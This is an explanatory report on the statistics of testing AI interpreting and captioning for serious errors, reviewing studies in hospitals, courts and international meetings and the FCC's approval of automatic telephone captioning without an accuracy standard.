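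In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), an AI system that turns plain-language descriptions into formal engineering models had no failures in 604 cases, which still allows a true failure rate as high as about 0.5%.

Each serious error in the test raises the number of cases needed:

| Serious errors found | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 100 | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
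|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

These figures are for 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a version for other confidence levels, and at 99% the 3,000 becomes about 4,600.

The shortest test also fails many good systems. If the threshold is one serious error in 1,000 conversations, an app that makes one in 2,000 is twice as good as required, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 conversations without a serious error. It would need an error rate of about 1 in 13,400 to have an 80% chance. A fairer test would use about 19,400 conversations and allow up to 12 serious errors, which would give the same app just over an 80% chance of passing. Vendors with good products therefore have a reason to want longer tests.

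### Can the tester stop early?

The guarantee no longer holds if a tester finds an error in the 3,000 cases, then extends the test to 4,750 and passes the system if no more turn up. A system exactly at the limit should pass only 5% of the time, but this second chance raises that to 7.6%, and further extensions would raise it again. Ordinary significance tests assume that the tester fixed the number of cases in advance. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who checks after every case and can continue for as long as they like will eventually get the result they want.

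Their solution belongs to a family of methods that treat a test as a series of bets. The tester starts with an imaginary dollar and, on each test case, bets that the system is better than the threshold requires. The odds ensure that the tester can't expect to make money if the system doesn't meet the threshold. For such a system, the chance of reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter when the tester stops. So once the dollar has grown to $20, the tester can declare a pass with 95% confidence.

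For a threshold of 1 in 1,000, one reasonable betting strategy needs about 6,000 cases without a serious error, plus about 1,400 more for each serious error. The 6,000 cases are twice the minimum for a test of fixed size, but testers can check the results at any time.

A tester can also bet that a system falls short of the requirement, which can expose a bad system very quickly. Suppose the requirement is 95% correct answers and the tester suspects the true rate is 80%. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 4 and each right one by 0.84, so three wrong answers in the first nine cases are enough to reject the system. Zhou and colleagues report firm conclusions from as few as 20 cases. Showing that an error is very rare still takes thousands of cases, because one error-free conversation provides little evidence under any betting scheme.

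### What if every language has to pass?

If a hospital requires a serious error rate below 1 in 1,000 in each of ten languages, it needs 3,000 conversations without a serious error in each language, or 30,000 in total. The rule of three applies to each group separately. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains this for age and sex in drug safety. If the hospital pools its languages instead, and only 30 of 3,000 conversations without a serious error are in Punjabi, the serious error rate in Punjabi could still be almost 10%.

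Testing ten languages also makes it more likely that the app passes in at least one by luck. If the app is exactly at the limit in all ten and the hospital approves each language that passes, the hospital has a 40% chance of wrongly approving at least one. Keeping that chance to about 5% takes about 5,300 clean cases per language. An app that is good enough can also fail by chance. If it has an 80% chance of passing in each language, it has only an 11% chance of passing in all ten.

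An app may also work less well for older speakers, people with regional accents or callers on bad phone lines, and nobody can test every combination. Zhou and colleagues propose that every group above a minimum size should meet the threshold, and they let the auditor search for the weakest one. Finding a group that fails proves there is a problem, but finding none is reassuring only if the auditor was good enough to find a weak group where one existed.

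It may be impossible to collect 3,000 test conversations in less common languages. Pooling their results with those for Spanish would hide the lack of evidence, and loosening the threshold would mean deliberately giving their speakers a worse service. I think the agency should follow the EMA's advice and admit that the app is unproven as a replacement for professionals in those languages.

The app may still be usable when no interpreter is available, because the threshold is then lower and takes less testing to verify. About 30 conversations without a serious error are enough to show that the app's serious error rate is below 10%, well under the invented hospital's 25% without any help.

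### What can make a clean test misleading?

All these calculations assume that the test cases are a random sample of real ones, that graders notice the errors, and that each case is independent of the others. Tests of AI often violate all three assumptions.

Scripted conversations are usually tidier than real ones. Wu and colleagues made ten variants of each of their 100 medical cases, changing details that shouldn't affect the advice, and every model did worse on the variants. A patient who interrupts herself and mixes two languages is probably a harder test than an actor reading a script.

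The measured error rate also depends on the mix of cases in the test. Suppose an app makes serious errors in 0.2% of conversations about appointments and 3% of those about symptoms. In a test where 80% of conversations are about appointments, its overall rate is 0.76%, which is below a ceiling of 1%. In a clinic where only 30% are about appointments, its rate is 2.16%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how to correct for this by reweighting each class of case by how often it will occur in real use. Reweighting can't correct for a kind of patient who wasn't in the test.

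Graders miss some errors and report others that didn't occur. When a study finds that a drug had no harmful effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If graders catch only 80% of serious errors, the required number of cases with no detected serious errors rises from 3,000 to 3,750.

False alarms matter more when errors are rare. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), an automatic grader flagged 78 of 1,664 AI answers as wrong. A cancer specialist reviewed the flagged answers and judged that 48 contained clinically significant errors, 15 contained insignificant ones and 15 were correct. This review couldn't show whether the grader had missed errors in the answers it didn't flag.

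Automatic grading isn't necessarily worse than human grading. On 1,410 individual judgments, Wu and colleagues' grader agreed with physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with each other (0.80 against 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). But the grader compares well partly because physicians disagree so much.

Errors that share a cause are the least obvious problem. If an app confuses two drug names, it may do so in every conversation that mentions them, so a tester learns much less from a thousand variations on a few scripts than from a thousand separate patients. In the study by Wu and colleagues, results for versions of the same case were correlated at 0.5 to 0.85, so by the standard formula their 1,100 items carry about as much information as 116 to 183 independent ones. The researchers allowed for this in their confidence intervals. A tester who ignored it and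 saw no errors in 1,100 results would claim an error rate below 0.3%, when the evidence supported only an upper limit of 1.6% to 2.6%. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets out a non-inferiority test for grouped data like this.

The same problem may affect the engineering example above. Its 604 cases came from four AI models, so there were probably about 151 prompts, each attempted by all four. If the models tend to fail on the same prompts, the limit could be as high as 2% instead of 0.5%.

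### How can an agency tell if performance gets worse?

A test shows how a system performed at the time, but patients, procedures and equipment change afterwards, which can affect its performance. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release. The paper covers only predictive models, such as risk scores, and describes monitoring as unsolved even for those.

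Dolin and colleagues would test whether performance has dropped by more than a set amount. Their monitoring test keeps a system in use unless the evidence shows it has become worse, whereas a non-inferiority test fails a system unless the evidence shows it is good enough. Under their test, an agency that collects very little data will never have to act. Essential services should also set a minimum number of cases to check each month, and suspend full replacement if they don't reach it.

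*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) recommends betting methods over ordinary significance tests because they allow continuous checking. Suppose an app's serious error rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. A monitor designed to catch a change of that size would raise an alarm after about 2,300 graded conversations on average. At a hospital with 50 interpreted conversations a day, that would take about six and a half weeks if staff graded every conversation, and more than a year if they graded one in ten.

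Sometimes an agency also learns only later whether a decision was correct, for example when a benefits applicant wins an appeal months afterward. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points to newer methods that look only for harmful changes, so that an agency doesn't suspend a system just because its users have changed. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), on credit-risk models, notes that a different mix of cases can alter measured performance, so a falling score doesn't always mean that the model has deteriorated.

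### Does an updated model need a new test?

Vendors often replace models, usually with ones that are better on average, but a higher average can hide tasks on which the new model does worse. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tested older and newer versions of two small open models on 2,000 exam questions, asking each question ten times. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5. It was reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254, so most of the gains and losses canceled out.

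A random-shuffling check showed that 254 declines could have occurred by chance, so the count isn't strong evidence by itself. The pattern by subject is more convincing. Qwen 3 got worse at law while improving in the other three subjects, and Llama 3.1 got worse at physics. A court that upgraded to Qwen 3 because of its higher average would have ended up with a model that was worse at law. These models date from 2024 and 2025 and are far weaker than today's best, which may behave differently.

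Asking each question only once was a poor way to find the changes. For the Llama models, it missed 42% of the questions where performance had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes it found were noise.

If testers could predict which answers an update would make worse, they could retest only those. Sheng and Lu (*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, 2026) tried this on six updates of small open models and found that the best warning sign varied with the task and the update. They also sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model, but this produced a clear overall gain in only one of the three cases they highlight, of 1.8 points. Their warning signs require access to a model's internal workings, which buyers of commercial systems usually don't have.

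For now, a system needs to be tested again after each update. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes automatically rerunning a fixed set of important cases and past failures whenever the vendor changes the model, its instructions or the documents it relies on. This is good at catching known problems that return, but it can't show that serious errors are still rare, because even 300 randomly sampled cases with no serious errors would only rule out a rate above 1 in 100.

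A full retest could cost much less than the original test. If the hospital keeps recordings of its 3,000 test conversations, with the patients' consent, it can run them through the new version and have people grade only the translations that changed in meaning. The hospital must keep the recordings secret from the vendor. When Wu and colleagues deliberately trained a model on the public part of their test, it scored almost perfectly on that part and much worse on the part they had kept private.

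## Is AI interpreting reliable enough for hospitals and courts?

Showing that serious errors occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations requires testing 3,000 conversations. Recent tests of AI interpreting are far smaller, and most don't measure serious errors per conversation. They do show large differences between tasks and between languages, which is enough to rule out some uses and make others look reasonable.

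### How does a machine interpret speech?

Most AI interpreting systems use a chain of steps called a cascade. Speech recognition turns the speaker's voice into text, machine translation turns that text into the other language, and speech synthesis reads the result aloud. Each step receives only the previous step's output, so the translation software typically gets text without the speaker's tone or the pause before an answer.

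Early mistakes in AI interpreting are hard to undo. Ding (2026), in *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, tested five commercial systems on an interview in which an executive mentioned "some engineering leads within Anthropic." One system's speech recognition wrote "leaks" instead of "leads" and put a question mark after "who," the word following "Anthropic." The Chinese translation then described a leak of engineering information and asked who was responsible. A human interpreter who misheard the word would probably have noticed that the rest of the sentence, about no longer writing code, had nothing to do with a leak.

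Errors also accumulate across the three steps. If each step handles 97% of sentences correctly, and no step repairs another's mistakes, only about 91% come out right. *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare* (Briva-Iglesias, 2026), a review of AI translation in health care, argues for testing the whole chain, because good scores on each step don't guarantee a faithful result.

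The translation step alone can be very good. *Simultaneous Interpreting and AI Text-Mediated Output* (Ioannidis, 2026) compared the official Greek interpreting of three European Parliament speeches with machine translation. The software worked from text, so it had no speech to recognize. According to Ding's summary of the results, the interpreting contained 49 errors (1.9 major errors per 1,000 words) and the machine translation 28 (1.4 major errors per 1,000 words). A vendor could truthfully quote figures like these to sell an app for noisy emergency rooms, even though they don't measure how well the app recognizes speech.

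Newer "direct" or "end-to-end" systems use a single model to translate speech without first producing a transcript. In principle, the model can use tone and emphasis, and it doesn't have to choose one reading of an unclear word before processing the whole sentence. It can still misrecognize speech, and without a transcript an auditor has less to check.

There is little evidence on whether direct systems make fewer serious errors. One of the products Ding tested, Doubao, may use a direct model, but the paper labels products with randomly assigned letters, so readers can't tell which results are Doubao's. Buyers can't tell from the screen whether a product uses a direct model, because direct models can also display a transcript. This matters less than it might seem for a reliability threshold, because the test should compare what the speaker said with what the listener received, regardless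 of the type of model.

### What did the WHO find when it tested Wordly?

In 2025, the interpreting team at the World Health Organization (WHO) tested Wordly, a commercial AI interpreting service, because departments short of money wanted to use AI at their meetings. According to WHO's *Report on WORDLY AI Interpretation*, the team used 18 speeches from the May 2024 World Health Assembly, three in each of WHO's six official languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). Wordly interpreted each speech into the other five languages, for a total of 90 interpretations.

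Graders scored the content of each one- or two-sentence segment as good (1), poor (0.5) or unacceptable (0). An interpretation needed 75% to pass, and a single "reputational risk," such as an error that would make a speaker look ridiculous or cause a diplomatic incident, was enough to disqualify it.

Only one of the 90 interpretations, from English into French, reached 75%. Scores ranged from 5% to 83%, with a mean of 46%, slightly below what an interpretation graded "poor" throughout would score. Each interpretation contained one to nine reputational risks, so none met both requirements. Interpretations into English did best, averaging 51%, and those into Chinese did worst, averaging 40%.

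Some errors were only embarrassing, such as Greece becoming "Chris," but others would be serious in a hospital. One speaker said maternal mortality had fallen "by about 70%." In the French and Russian versions, it had fallen "to about 70%," which turns a 70% reduction into a 30% one. Hepatitis in a French speech became Ebola in Arabic. In the spoken Arabic output, wrong vowels sometimes changed the meaning of a word. Wordly also sometimes fell more than 32 seconds behind the speaker, while human interpreters usually stay within five seconds, and it sometimes left out the last sentences of a speech.

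These figures are weaker evidence about AI interpreting in general than they seem. The graders were WHO interpreters and translators, helped by two current or former interpreting teachers, so some of them were judging technology that could replace them. The team also chose the speeches for their difficulty. Half were very fast, and 13 of the 18 contained many numbers.

More importantly, the test set a required score but didn't score human interpreters on the same speeches, so it can't show how much worse Wordly was than the people it might replace. A good professional might also fall below 75% on the hardest speeches, and would probably create a reputational risk at least once in 90 attempts. However, biased grading is unlikely to explain the whole result, because translating "by" as "to" is wrong no matter who is grading.

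The WHO team treats the test as a baseline for later tests. It advises against using AI interpreting at meetings with outsiders but accepts it for internal staff meetings, preferably with someone present who understands the languages.

### How do human interpreters score on the same speech?

Two other tests compared AI with human interpreters. *Experimenting with Machine Interpreting in the PL-EN Language Pair* (Korybski, Figiel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test held in June 2025 at the University of Warsaw, during a live lecture with questions. Two interpreters accredited by the European Union, two final-year students and two commercial AI services interpreted the event at the same time, between Polish and English. In samples totaling 2,073 words, the accredited interpreters made 11 errors, the students 27, and the AI services 53 and 51.

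This count gives every error the same weight, but some of the AI's errors were clearly serious. The Polish speaker told of a Japanese woman who kills herself after her child is taken from her. In one service's version, people "receive the Japanese" and "he commits suicide."

Ding's test, from February 2026, is larger and more favorable to AI. It compared the five systems with 14 professional interpreters and 12 advanced students, all working from English into Chinese. They interpreted a prepared speech by former British prime minister Rishi Sunak and an unscripted interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, each divided into two parts. Two expert raters counted errors of meaning, weighting each major error as five minor ones.

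The best system outperformed 22 of the 26 people on one part of the speech and 21 on the other. On the two parts of the interview, the same system outperformed 3 and 6 people, and no system outperformed more than 10. Two of the five systems did worse than all 26 people on both the speech and the interview. A hospital therefore can't rely on a good result for "AI interpreting" unless the system tested is the one it intends to use.

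Even on the speech, where the totals were similar, the AI and human interpreters made different kinds of error. In the second part of the speech, the best system made four major errors of meaning, compared with an average of 1.2 among the eight best humans. It left out no minor details, while those eight left out an average of about six each, not counting items dropped from lists. A distortion can make listeners believe something false without warning, whereas an omission leaves them with less information. Ding acknowledges that the study didn't check how the errors affected listeners.

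The comparison between the speech and the interview rests on one recording of each. The interview was also faster, at about 170 words a minute compared with 140, so the lack of a script may not be the only reason the systems did worse on it. But the errors suggest that conversation is a particular problem. None of the five products kept track of who was speaking. When the guest said "thank you for having me" and the host replied "Not at all," the best system merged the two remarks and thanked the host for not having the guest there in person.

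Better speech recognition would fix only part of this. The raters traced four of the best system's five major errors in the second part of the speech to recognition, but only two of eleven in the first part of the interview. Four of the five systems also translated "march" as the month in a sentence about AI's steady progress.

A triage interview or cross-examination is much more like Ding's interview than the prepared speech. Both also depend on whether the listener understands, which error counts don't measure. Matsushita tested comprehension with 56 journalists who followed a press conference on climate. Those who listened to professional interpreters scored 4.5 out of 10, and those who used an AI service from KUDO scored 3.7. Such a test needs a human comparison, because 3.7 would look disastrous without the 4.5 beside it.

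Human interpreters can interrupt to ask what someone meant. *Toward Machine Interpreting* (2025) observes that speech translation systems are "rather static" and don't adapt to situations as interpreters do. In *Bridging the Usability Gap*, Fantinuoli (2026) uses the term "accuracy illusion" for systems that look accurate on paper but fail to support a real conversation.

### Did LingualAI match certified medical interpreters?

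*Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, May 2026) is the most relevant medical test. It is a non-inferiority study of LingualAI, an app developed at UTHealth Houston. The researchers wrote three English–Spanish scenarios set in an ear, nose and throat clinic, with 33 lines in total. Two pairs of native speakers recorded the lines, and both the app and two certified medical interpreters translated them.

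LingualAI is a cascade with an added step between speech recognition and translation that uses earlier dialogue and medical vocabulary to refine the text. Nine bilingual clinicians rated the audio from 1 to 5 without being told which versions came from the app. The researchers decided in advance that the app would pass wherever the upper 95% confidence limit for the interpreters' lead was below a margin of 0.30 points.

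| Quality rated | Interpreters' average lead | Upper confidence limit | Did the app pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | 0.07 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Meaning | 0.13 | 0.23 | Yes |
| Completeness | 0.14 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Vocabulary | 0.18 | 0.32 | No |
| Clarity | 0.50 | 0.72 | No |
| Overall quality | 0.58 | 0.81 | No |
| Confidence in clinical use | 0.61 | 0.84 | No |

Raters found the app's voice flat and oddly paced. Singh and colleagues conclude that the app preserves clinical meaning and that its main problem is delivery.

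The result for meaning depends on the margin. When the researchers tried a stricter margin of 0.20 on the first two scenarios, only terminology passed. They chose 0.30 partly because the clinicians thought a difference of that size would begin to affect confidence in clinical use, which is an argument for a smaller margin.

A more serious problem is that an average rating can hide a disastrous error. The study included 38 paired comparisons for each quality. Suppose the app had matched the interpreters in 37 of them but, in the other, translated "stop taking this" as "keep taking this," and every rater had given it 1 and the interpreters 5. The interpreters' average lead would be 0.11 and the upper limit 0.28, so the app would still pass the test for meaning. Nothing suggests that LingualAI made such an error.

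Agreement among the clinicians was also low, at 0.31 overall on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The researchers hadn't trained them to apply the rating scale in the same way, and fatigue reduced their number from eight in the first scenario to four in the third. The figure is low partly because most ratings were 5s, which left little variation for raters to agree about. Differences in strictness also matter less because strict raters would mark down both the app and the interpreters. But when raters agree this little, a lead of 0.13 points is hard to interpret.

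No patients took part, so the study can't show whether anyone would have taken the right dose or understood an operation before agreeing to it. The scripted lines also contained no interruptions or background noise. The app averaged 9.7 seconds per message, or more than five minutes over 33 lines.

Hospitals will be interested anyway because the app is much cheaper. Singh and colleagues estimate that a ten-minute conversation costs 3 or 4 cents with the app and $6.90 to $10.60 with a telephone or video interpreter. They still advise against replacing interpreters, and propose that the app handle routine exchanges and call in a certified interpreter for important decisions or when its confidence is low.

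### How well does AI handle real doctors and less common languages?

Real doctors are harder to interpret than scripted ones because they hesitate, restart sentences and change the subject. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, August 2026) compared the two on 14 passages from recorded clinic visits, averaging 79 words each. In early 2026, a researcher read the passages aloud in English to the app, which translated them into six languages. Interpreters translated the same passages from the original recordings. Other translators then translated all the versions back into English, and a clinician who didn't know which were the app's judged whether the errors mattered medically.

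| Language | App: clinically wrong passages, out of 14 | Interpreter: clinically wrong passages, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |
| All six | 28 of 84 (33.3%) | 4 of 84 (4.8%) |

One clinically significant error changed "Every morning even if you don't have a headache" to "If you don't have a headache every morning." A patient who heard that might skip a daily medicine.

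The comparison was fairly generous to the app. A researcher read aloud to the app, while the interpreters worked from the original recordings. The interpreters had taken four-week courses and had no national certification, so they were closer to average professionals than to the best ones. In Amharic, the app did almost as well as the interpreter, but there was only one interpreter per language, so this result may be due more to that person than to the language.

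Other features make the results less certain. After a joint trial on 20 passages, one researcher checked the app's translations and another checked the interpreters'. One may have been stricter than the other, which could have affected which errors reached the clinician. For Burmese and Swahili, the study reports more clinically wrong passages than linguistically wrong ones, even though the clinician was supposed to review only passages already marked as wrong.

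The samples are also tiny. Two errors in 14 passages are compatible with a true error rate from about 2% to 43%, and even the Spanish interpreter's perfect score is compatible with a rate of up to about 19%. The difference in error rates between the two common languages (14% of passages) and the four less common ones (43%) is harder to attribute to chance.

Rates per passage also understate the risk per visit. If a doctor speaks five passages of this length and each translation has a 14% chance of being clinically wrong, the chance of at least one such error is about 54%, assuming errors are independent. This estimate is for Spanish, one of the app's two best languages, and excludes errors in translating what the patient says, which the study didn't test.

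AI is further ahead in written translation than in interpreting, but its quality is just as uneven. Briva-Iglesias describes one study in which GPT-4o's Spanish versions of instructions for children's care were comparable to professional translations. In another, covering Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali, AI was non-inferior only in Spanish. *Beyond translation* cites a 2025 test of discharge instructions in which more than 90% of sentences in Spanish and Chinese were accurate. In Russian, accuracy was about 89% for GPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate, and up to 6% of instruction sets contained potentially harmful errors.

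Russian has far more speakers than Somali, so an agency can't assume that a widely spoken language is safe. It also can't choose one tool for all languages just because that tool works well in Spanish. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* cites research in which ChatGPT was better than Google Translate in Spanish but worse in Vietnamese.

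New trials may not soon show how reliable AI is in the languages where it seems weakest. The Australian hospital network Monash Health began testing an AI translation tool in 2026 with ten commonly spoken languages (Lagonsin, 2026, *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals*). Starting with common languages is sensible because it helps the most patients, but the trial will provide little evidence about the weaker ones. Briva-Iglesias calls for explicit thresholds below which digital tools shouldn't displace professionals, and for separate results by language, dialect and accent.

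### Can the medical record reveal an interpreting error?

Checking the notes after a visit may not catch an interpreter's mistakes. Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to the visit and draft the notes, and these can repeat the mistakes. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) tested two scribes in August 2025 on five scripted English–Spanish visits. A student playing the interpreter made 20 deliberate errors. One scribe carried 11 of them into its notes and the other carried 12.

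Errors in interpreting the patient's words were the most likely to reach the record. One scribe copied 8 out of 10 of these errors and the other copied 10 out of 10, but they copied only 3 and 2 out of 10 errors in interpreting the clinician's words. In one visit, the clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood, and the interpreter mentioned only the blood. Both scribes recorded that the patient had denied having black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding, even though the patient had never heard that question.

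A correct note can be misleading too. In another visit, the clinician said to take two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, but the interpreter said every four. Both scribes correctly wrote six. Rabotin and colleagues count this as an error that didn't spread, and the notes do match what the clinician said. But the patient went home with the wrong instructions, and anyone reading the notes would conclude that the interpreting had been fine.

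The scribes weren't always misled. One picked up "wheezes" from the patient's Spanish after the interpreter had left it out. The percentages are only a rough guide because the study used 20 scripted errors and software from August 2025. It also used a human interpreter, so it doesn't show what would happen if an app did the interpreting. The study suggests that hospitals need to keep the audio to measure interpreting errors.

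### What does this mean for courts?

A shortage of interpreters gives courts a strong reason to consider AI. Cook County, which includes Chicago, has fewer than 30 full-time court interpreters, according to *Court Interpreter Shortages Leave Defendants Waiting for Justice* (Austin, 2026). But none of these tests used courtroom speech, so any conclusion about courts has to be drawn from similar situations.

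Individual cases show that AI interpreting can cause harm. The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), a blog post for interpreters, includes a case in which evidence was suppressed because a machine hadn't conveyed a police officer's question. Interpreters have an interest in collecting such stories, which can't show how often machines fail.

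Ding's interview is the closest comparison to testimony because its questions and answers are unscripted. Courtrooms are probably harder, because lawyers object, witnesses talk over them, and a short answer can decide a case. A system that merges "Not at all" with the previous speaker's words could reverse the meaning of a witness's testimony.

Courts also need a different measure of quality. Ding's raters marked systems down for copying hesitations and false starts into Chinese, and Ding considers leaving out minor details a skill of good conference interpreters. Court interpreters are generally expected to keep both the hesitations and the details, because a hesitation may affect whether the jury believes a witness, and a minor detail may contradict other evidence. A system could therefore improve its conference score by becoming worse at interpreting testimony. In the United States, the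 official transcript usually contains only the English, so an appeals court can't see the error unless someone kept a recording.

### Which uses are reasonable now?

The tests don't justify fully replacing interpreters for diagnosis, treatment or testimony in any language. They used software from early 2026 or before, and today's best systems may be better. Vendors can test these newer systems, but until they do, the rate of serious errors is unknown.

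For routine matters in Spanish, such as appointment times and directions, an app could reasonably work alone after a fairly small local test. Mistakes in these matters usually have minor consequences, and people often notice them. The app should still show dates and times in writing, because Wordly often made errors with figures.

It is less clear whether a doctor should use an app to take a medical history in Spanish when no interpreter is available. LingualAI's results for meaning suggest that a good medical app may be better than gestures, although the study didn't compare the two. The doctor should treat the answers as provisional and call an interpreter before doing anything hard to reverse. Consent, medication changes and discharge instructions should wait for a professional interpreter whenever the delay is safe, which is broadly consistent with existing US guidance.

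In Burmese and Swahili, about half of Google Translate's passages were clinically wrong, so an app could easily give the doctor false confidence and be worse than nothing. A telephone interpreter is a much better stopgap. For times when none is available, a hospital could have professionals translate and record a few essential questions that patients can answer by nodding or pointing.

Courts can do something similar with the explanations of rights and procedures that judges read out at many hearings. AI interprets this kind of planned speech best, but the wording hardly changes, so a certified interpreter can record it once in each language. That would leave the scarce interpreters more time for testimony, where the evidence for AI is weakest.

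## What happened when automatic telephone captioning was approved before a quality standard existed?

Of the four services, telephone captioning has gone furthest toward replacing people entirely. In July 2021, human captioners worked on about 85% of captioned call minutes in the United States. By December 2023, software captioned about 85% of the minutes alone. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the service and sets its prices, allowed this change without a numerical accuracy standard. The software may well make fewer errors than the captioners did, but the evidence the FCC relied on can't show whether the software makes fewer serious ones.

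### Who uses captioned calls, and who pays for them?

Telephone captioning is for people who can speak but have trouble hearing on the phone. They listen to the other person while reading captions of their words on a special phone or in an app. Until 2020, every call had a captioner (officially a "communications assistant"), who usually used speech-recognition software to produce the captions. Automatic captioning uses speech recognition without a captioner.

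A public fund covers the whole cost. Telephone companies must pay a share of their revenue into the fund, which pays captioning companies by the minute. According to the FCC's June order, *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2026), the fund needs about $1.56 billion for the year that began in July 2026, including money for other relay services such as sign-language interpreting by video.

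By law, relay services must be "functionally equivalent" to an ordinary call between hearing people, which is a harder standard than matching a human captioner. But the FCC's rules include few numerical requirements. Companies must answer 85% of calls within 10 seconds and be able to caption 60 words a minute. Captions must also be "verbatim," keep up with the speaker and show "competent" spelling and grammar, but the rules set no limit on errors.

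### Approval came first

In October 2017, the FCC's Disability Advisory Committee, a group of outside advisers, asked the agency to fill this gap. Its *Methods for Assessing the Quality of IP Captioned Telephone Service (IPCTS)* (2017) called for research to find the baseline accuracy every company should reach and how much delay makes a conversation hard to follow. The committee wanted the tests to use natural two-way conversations and a range of accents and ages. It also asked whether some words should count for more than others. The FCC had requested this advice with automatic captions in mind.

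Eight months later, the FCC ruled that companies could caption calls without a human captioner, a decision summarized in its *IP CTS Modernization and Reform* (2018). Applicants had to show that they would meet the existing standards. The FCC argued that introducing the technology without delay would let it collect data for better rules. That is a reasonable argument for a pilot if the data arrive before the pilot becomes the normal service.

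The Clear2Connect Coalition (2019) objected that the FCC was still developing the measures needed to test automatic captions properly. The FCC began certifying companies in 2020 anyway. It approved two, MachineGenius and Clarity, before it proposed numerical measures of accuracy and delay that October. It approved a third, InnoCaption, in December.

These certifications were conditional, which meant that a company could start collecting money from the fund while the FCC checked how the service performed on real calls. As evidence of accuracy, the FCC looked at word error rates from its National Test Lab, which the nonprofit MITRE runs. The FCC's *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2021), the order that approved a fourth company, ClearCaptions, gives the results for all four:

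| Captions from | Approved | Word error rate across the lab's call scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| MachineGenius | 2020 | 2.7% to 8.2% |
| Clarity | 2020 | 6.3% to 35.9% |
| InnoCaption | 2020 | 4.2% to 12.0% |
| ClearCaptions | 2021 | 3.5% to 14.8% |
| Companies using captioners | Already in service | 8.9% to 19.5% |

At its worst, Clarity got more than one word in three wrong. A caption reader would struggle to follow that, but it didn't count as a failing score because there was no required accuracy level.

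### What evidence did the FCC accept?

In its April 2021 ClearCaptions order, the FCC reached a decision without a quality threshold. Some of the evidence came from ClearCaptions, which ran 600 test calls from 10 scripts and found that its software was more accurate on average than its captioners on nine of the scripts. The company calculated that the software had about a 74% chance of being more accurate on an individual call.

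The effect on users depends on how the other 26% of calls were distributed. If they were spread randomly, most people would still be better off over a month, but if they mostly involved the same kinds of speaker, some users would be worse off on nearly every call. ClearCaptions designed its scripts to match the characteristics of more than 80% of its calls, so up to one call in five may have been of a type it didn't test. The 600 calls were also far from independent, because they used only 10 scripts.

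ClearCaptions also hired a consulting firm, Cositics, which measured an average delay of 4 seconds for the software and just over 5 for the industry's captioners. For reliability, the FCC accepted a promise from the company's speech-recognition supplier to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to keep the system running 99.99% of the time.

The lab's results also favored the software, and they are stronger evidence because ClearCaptions didn't produce or commission them. The software had lower error rates, and its median delays ranged from 2.8 to 6.1 seconds, compared with 5.2 to 17.8 seconds for services with captioners. A delay of 17.8 seconds can ruin a conversation, because the other person may ask whether the caption user is still there before their first answer appears on the user's screen.

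The FCC's best evidence suggested that automatic captioning was faster than the existing service and made fewer errors on average, so the product it approved wasn't plainly worse. But the FCC had no count of serious errors and no required level of performance set in advance. Each new applicant's results only had to look "comparable" to those of earlier applicants, including Clarity.

### Why did the software take over so quickly?

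ClearCaptions told the FCC that it would begin by using automatic captions in a "limited overflow role," when all its captioners were busy. CaptionCall, another large company, won conditional approval for the same purpose in August 2021 (FCC, 2021). This was a sensible place to start, because a caller is better off with software than waiting in a queue.

Automatic captioning initially handled overflow but soon became the main service. The FCC's *TRS Fund Support for Internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service Compensation* (2024) puts the automatic share of minutes at about 15% in July 2021, 43.5% in 2022 and 74.6% in 2023.

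Money probably explains much of this. The fund paid $1.30 a minute whether or not a captioner took part. In 2023, automatic captions cost companies about $0.60 a minute and human-assisted ones $1.04, so a company kept 70 cents from each automatic minute and 26 cents from each human-assisted one. For 2024, companies expected the human-assisted cost to reach $1.32, a loss of 2 cents a minute.

Users' preferences also played a part. The FCC found that people increasingly chose automatic captions when they had a choice. But it also found that human captioners handled a substantially larger share of minutes at companies that let users choose than at companies that chose for them, so some users were apparently getting software when they would have picked a person.

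In July 2024, the FCC set separate payment rates for automatic and human-assisted captioning. Several parties had argued that it should set quality measures first, but the FCC replied that it didn't need them to conclude that 70 cents of profit on 60 cents of cost was too much. It added that a single rate encourages companies to use the cheaper method "regardless of whether the quality is better or worse."

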